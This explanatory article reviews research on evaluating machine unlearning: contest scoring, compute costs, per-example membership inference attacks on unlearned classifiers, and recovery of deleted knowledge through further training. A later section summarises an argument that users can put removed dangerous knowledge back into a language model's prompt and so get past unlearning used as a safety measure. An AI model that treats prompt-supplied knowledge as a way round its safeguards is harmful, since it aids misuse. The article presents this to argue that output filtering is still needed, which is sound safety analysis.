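### Was the comparison fair?

The contest teams spent up to eleven weeks improving their entries against this score, whereas the designers of SCRUB and the other published methods had different goals and measures. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that this gave the entrants "a strong advantage".

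They tried to compensate by tuning the older methods generously. For most of them, they tried three values for each of three settings, ran each of the 27 combinations ten times, and kept the one with the best average final score. A company wouldn't normally have this much help, since computing the score requires hundreds of retrained models. But tuning can only adjust an existing design, while the entrants could discard designs that scored badly on the leaderboard. So the contest produced better algorithms for this score, but it didn't test whether they are better for other purposes, such as correcting bad labels.

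### What it costs to measure forgetting

The other difficulty is the amount of computation. In the most careful version of the evaluation, the researchers used 1,024 unlearned and 1,024 retrained models for one estimate of F, and repeated this 20 times with new models to find out how much the estimate varied. They also tried cheaper versions:

| Version | Original models to train | Retrained models to train |
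|---|---:|---:|
| New models for every estimate | 20,480 | 20,480 |
| Resample from a fixed pool | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Reuse the same models for all 20 estimates | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| As above, but with a single original model | 1 | 1,024 |

The first three versions gave similar scores and ranked the algorithms the same way, so the full amount of computation is usually unnecessary. The last version, the kind used in the contest, had 512 retrained models and one estimate, and it underestimated Fanchuan. Fanchuan adds no random noise, so when every run starts from the same original model, the results may be too alike to cover the range that retraining would produce.

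Even the version of the evaluation that needs the least compute takes hundreds of rounds of retraining to check an algorithm meant to avoid retraining. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that doing this for every deletion would defeat the purpose of approximate unlearning. They propose testing an algorithm thoroughly once, then using it for many deletions. This works only if good results on one forget set carry over to others, and the evidence so far is mixed. Performance on FEMNIST was uneven, and Zhao and colleagues showed that an algorithm can succeed on one forget set and fail on another from the same dataset.

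Reusing the retrained models is a more practical way to save computation when comparing algorithms. The released code stores them, so testing a second algorithm on the same forget set requires only new unlearning runs. In *Data-Unlearn-Bench*, Rinberg, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) also published more than 100 original models for each of two image datasets and more than 100 retrained models for each of 13 forget sets.

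Their benchmark uses a different score, KLoM, which Georgiev, Park and colleagues introduced in *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024). KLoM uses the same rescaled confidence as the contest score, also taken from many unlearned and many retrained models. It sorts each group's values into a histogram and computes the KL divergence between the two, whereas the contest score looks for the best attack. Researchers can compute KLoM on retained and new images as well as deleted ones, so it can detect changes in confidence on the retain set that the contest score would miss if accuracy stayed the same.

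Rinberg and colleagues found that 100 models of each kind, about a fifth of the number in the contest, were enough for a reliable result. That makes it much easier for a research group to test a new algorithm on the 13 forget sets in Rinberg's study. A company with its own classifier and deletion requests would still have to train the comparison models itself.

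## What can a model that passes an unlearning test still reveal?

Companies can test an unlearned model without training hundreds of others by running a simple membership inference attack on it. But the attack may fail only because it is weak. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes, Shumailov, Triantafillou and colleagues (2024) argued that most unlearning research had relied on weak attacks and so overestimated how well its algorithms protect privacy.

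### Population and per-example attacks

A *population attack*, such as the simple attack on SCRUB, applies one decision rule to every example, even though some images are much easier to classify than others. Suppose an unlearned age classifier is 73% confident of the 34-year-old's correct age group. That figure is unremarkable among thousands of faces, so a population attack would probably ignore it. But if models that have never seen her photograph are usually about 95% confident, because her face is so typical, then 73% is suspiciously low.

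A *per-example attack* can notice this because it builds a separate rule for each photograph. One of the strongest is LiRA, the Likelihood Ratio Attack, which Carlini and colleagues published in 2022. The attacker trains many "shadow models" on similar data and therefore knows which photographs each of them has seen. Kurmanji and colleagues adapted it to unlearning in the SCRUB paper:

1. Train shadow models on random halves of the data, then run the unlearning algorithm on each of them with many different forget sets.
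2. For one photograph, collect the confidence of models that trained on it and then unlearned it, and of models that never saw it. Rescale each confidence p as log(p / (1 − p)), as in the contest score.
3. Fit a bell curve to each of the two groups.
4. Query the model under attack and see which curve fits its answer better.

If f is the height of the "unlearned" curve at the observed value and u is the height of the "never seen" curve, the attacker's estimate of the probability that the company deleted the photograph is

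f / (f + u).

Suppose the rescaled confidences for the 34-year-old centre on 0.5 (62% confidence) after unlearning and on 3 (95%) in models that never saw her, each with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier's 73% rescales to 1, for which the formula gives 0.87. The attacker would therefore be fairly sure that she had asked for deletion.

Kurmanji and colleagues trained 256 shadow models on CIFAR-10 and unlearned 200 images of one class at a time. They report 10,000 unlearning runs for *each* shadow model, or more than 2.5 million. Hayes and colleagues later used almost the same design with 40 runs per model, 10,240 in all, so the 10,000 may be the total for all 256 models. Across six target models, SCRUB+R outperformed other methods most clearly when the attacker had to keep false positives low, though NegGrad+ also did well.

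### What the stronger attack found

SCRUB outperformed its rivals but was still not safe. Hayes and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and compared U-LiRA, their own version of the per-example attack, with the best population attack they could find. Before any unlearning, both attacks were right more than 85% of the time. After unlearning with SCRUB or with SPARSITY, a method that pushes many weights towards zero, the population attack's accuracy fell below 60%, while U-LiRA's was still over 70%. U-LiRA did better even though the researchers gave the population attack an advantage by letting it learn from labelled outputs of the model it was attacking.

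The weaker attack did rank the unlearning algorithms in a similar order. A research group could therefore use it to choose between two algorithms, but not to tell a user that her data are safe.

The averages also obscure large differences between images. Hayes and colleagues estimated each image's risk before and after unlearning, averaging over 100 models whose forget set included that image. Most algorithms lowered the risk for most images, but every algorithm raised it for some, and anyone whose image was among those would have been better off not asking for deletion.

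Unlearning can also reduce privacy for people who didn't ask for their data to be deleted. The attack's confidence rose for over half of the retained images with SCRUB and SPARSITY, and for nearly 70% with NegGrad+. This is probably because the model can overfit further to those images when it is repaired on the retain set. Hayes and colleagues suggest doing the repair with differential privacy, but they did not test this.

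These networks leaked an unusual amount about their training data even before unlearning. The researchers trained them on half the data and without the usual data augmentation (randomly altering images to reduce overfitting), and the networks reached only 73% accuracy on new images. The exact percentages would probably be different for a better-trained classifier.

The group also tested PaLM 2, a Google language model. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary questions and answers plus 300 they had written to be forgotten: 100 random strings, 100 invented private facts such as a person's salary, and 100 false or adversarial answers, including one that the moon is made of cheddar cheese and cardboard. They used two simple unlearning methods, reversed training on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set, but did not try SCRUB, which its designers had built for classifiers. The per-example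 attack was always at least 80% accurate on the private facts and the false answers.

### Why one stopping point cannot protect everyone

The results differed for the random strings. When the unlearning method was ordinary training on the retain set, the strings were hardest to detect after two passes. In another case of overforgetting, the attack then became more accurate, and by the tenth pass it was as accurate as it had been before unlearning.

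The company can't simply stop at one ideal point, because different examples reach theirs at different times. Suppose the forget set contains a typical face and a face with the wrong age label, and the original model gives both labels 99% confidence. A retrained model might give the typical face's label 95% and the wrong label 2%, so the mislabeled face needs much more unlearning. SCRUB+R stops where the average error looks right, which may be the wrong point for both faces, and a per-example attack exploits every example for which it is wrong.

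Hayes and colleagues tried to fix this for the random strings by removing each one from the unlearning process once the model assigned it a lower probability than models never trained on it did. They ended the run when more than half of the strings had been removed. The attack still scored over 75%. The probability of many strings kept falling after their removal, probably because the model was learning to assign a low probability to every random string.

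Whether the attack exposes a person can also depend on how the software happened to shuffle the training data. For one image, the researchers made 100 unlearned models that differed only in the order of the training batches. On average, the attack was over 90% confident that the image had been in the training data, but it was wrong about ten of the models.

### Choosing whom to attack

U-LiRA can be too weak because it assumes bell-curve distributions. In an artificial example with a two-humped distribution, it scored about 58%, while a version that fitted a more flexible curve scored nearly 80%. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, used flexible curves in an attack called RULI. They also changed the comparison. An outsider sees only the unlearned model, so RULI compares that model's answers on deleted images with the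 answers unlearned models give on images they never trained on.

Their more important criticism concerns the choice of images. Most studies attack a random sample, and most images in a random sample are typical ones that a model hardly needs to memorize. Naderloui and colleagues instead picked images that an ordinary LiRA attack had found easy to identify, and had the model unlearn them together with well-protected ones. For SCRUB on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs, they found:

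| Attack | Images attacked | Accuracy | Deleted images caught with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| U-LiRA | Random, from one class | 53.8% | 1.1% |
| U-LiRA | Vulnerable | 62.8% | 8.6% |
| RULI | Random, from one class | 53.3% | 1.7% |
| RULI | Vulnerable | 65.5% | 11.8% |

The last column is the share of deleted images that the attacker identifies while wrongly flagging only 1% of the others, so guessing would score 1%. Most of the improvement came from the choice of images, and a little came from the new attack.

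The first row is far below the 70% that Hayes and colleagues reported for SCRUB. Naderloui and colleagues wrote their own version of U-LiRA, and their networks were at least 88% accurate, so less overfitting may explain part of the gap. An algorithm's measured privacy also depends on the model it was applied to.

Real deletion requests will usually mix vulnerable and protected images, and RULI also scored higher on the vulnerable ones when the two were deleted together. In a single run against SCRUB, it scored 68.3% on the vulnerable images in a mixed forget set, compared with 54.5% when the set held only vulnerable images. The researchers suspect that averaging the updates over a mixed batch leaves the memorized images with too little unlearning. This fits with the success of RUM, which unlearns such groups separately.

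RULI has a separate test of whether an unlearned model's answers can be told apart from a retrained model's. SPARSITY almost passed the privacy test, at 54.4%, but did much worse on this one, at 81.1%. An algorithm can change a model's behaviour on both deleted and unseen images, which hides the deletions but leaves the model quite different from a retrained one. Some of that change also makes the model less accurate on images it was supposed to keep. On the vulnerable ones, retrained networks were 96% accurate, while unlearned networks averaged only 65%.

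Text appears to be no easier to unlearn. When Naderloui and colleagues had small language models unlearn seven-token sequences, RULI identified up to 54% of the deleted sequences with a 1% false-alarm rate. In *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2025), Du and colleagues used a stricter attack called U-LiRA+ and could also detect unlearned texts with high confidence. Such attacks are currently impractical on the largest language models because each attack requires many shadow models.

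### Does forgetting last?

All these attacks only query the model, but someone who has the weights can also train it further. Researchers had already found that language models can recover "unlearned" knowledge after a little training on seemingly unrelated text, but it is hard to say what a language model should still know after unlearning. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025, with Triantafillou as last author) therefore studies image classifiers, for which every result can be compared with a retrained model.

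Their main forget set was 500 atypical aeroplane images from CIFAR-10. Typical images would have been uninformative, because a model retrained without them still classifies them correctly. After unlearning with SCRUB and several other methods, accuracy on the forget set was around 50%, about the same as for the retrained model. The researchers then trained the unlearned models a little more, using only the retain set. Accuracy on the deleted images rose to nearly 100%, although the models had not seen any of them again. The retrained model received the same extra training and stayed at about 50%.

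The information must therefore have survived in the weights. A simple population attack did not detect it, scoring 51.6% on SCRUB and 52.2% on the retrained model. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack might have done better.

The experiment assumes an attacker who has the weights and the retained data, which few outsiders would have for a company's private age classifier. But the company has both, and if it routinely updates the classifier on the photographs it kept, it could bring back what it had removed without an attack.

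The best predictor of a method's resistance was how far it had moved the weights from the original model's. SCRUB and the other vulnerable methods had moved them only a little. The researchers also averaged the original and unlearned weights in different proportions. For SCRUB, every mixture worked well, whereas mixtures of the original and retrained models worked badly. SCRUB had apparently produced a model that gave different answers but was close to the original and easy to push back toward it.

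The remedy they propose is to move the weights further on purpose. *Weight Distortion* adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the model by training on the retain set, much as the contest team Seif did with some of the layers. *Weight Dist Reg* rewards the model during unlearning for moving away from the original weights. The group also tried both on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs:

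| Method | Forget-set accuracy after unlearning | After further training | Test accuracy after further training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Retrained model | 67.5% | 63.5% | 86.4% |
| SCRUB | 85.7% | 93.4% | 86.5% |
| Weight Distortion | 74.0% | 78.9% | 84.7% |
| Weight Dist Reg | 84.4% | 73.9% | 84.3% |

SCRUB had not forgotten much here even before the extra training, so this is a weaker demonstration than the CIFAR-10 one. The new methods ended closer to the retrained model but lost about two points of test accuracy. Across the experiments, the methods that best resisted the extra training tended to have the lowest test accuracy. Weight Dist Reg also stopped resisting it when the researchers moved to a larger network, ResNet-34, without retuning.

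### When the knowledge comes back in the prompt

Suppose unlearning worked perfectly and permanently. For an age classifier, that would settle the matter. For a language model it may not, according to *UnUnlearning* (2024), a position paper by Shumailov, Hayes, Triantafillou and colleagues. It concerns the use of unlearning to stop a model from doing something, such as explaining how to make a dangerous chemical, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

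1. Developers remove the dangerous knowledge but want to keep the model's general abilities, including its ordinary chemistry.
2. One of those abilities is in-context learning, which means using information in the prompt without any change to the weights.
3. A user can therefore put the missing knowledge into the prompt, and the model can reason with it as if it had never been removed.
4. This works even against exact unlearning, because a retrained model can read a prompt too.
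5. Developers who want to prevent the dangerous answer therefore still need to filter what goes into the model or what comes out.

One objection is that the model reveals nothing, because whoever supplies the knowledge must already have it. This is convincing for isolated facts. If a model has unlearned someone's phone number, a user who types the number into the prompt learns nothing from seeing it repeated.

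It is less convincing for knowledge that people have to assemble or apply. A user might find a few technical documents without understanding them, and the model could explain them, combine them and correct the user's mistakes. One expert can also write a prompt that thousands of others copy, and a model with a search tool can fetch the documents itself. Unlearning still makes misuse harder, because somebody has to find the missing material, but it can't be the only safeguard.

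### Removing information and suppressing outputs

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, a NeurIPS 2025 position paper that Triantafillou co-authored with Cooper and others, distinguishes between removing information from a model and suppressing its outputs, for example with a filter or by training the model to refuse. Policymakers often expect one to achieve the other. But a filter leaves the information in the weights, and a model retrained without certain documents may still produce similar content from what it learned elsewhere.

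In privacy law, this means that a company that only blocks a person's name from appearing in answers has not erased that person's data. Even after the company removes the records the person asked it to delete, the model may still reveal the facts in them if other people's posts mention those facts or the model can infer them.

Similarly, in copyright disputes, an image generator retrained without any frames from a film might still draw the film's hero, because it can learn the character's appearance from reviews, advertisements and fan art. Removing the frames addresses a legal complaint about copying the film for training, at least for the new model, but if the complaint is that the pictures look too much like the hero, the developer needs some control over outputs.

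Safety is the hardest case for removal because it is often unclear what to remove. The same chemistry can help someone design a medicine or a poison, and whether an answer is harmful may depend on what the user does with it later. Deleting a list of dangerous documents doesn't solve this problem, and neither does a filter that checks each answer separately.
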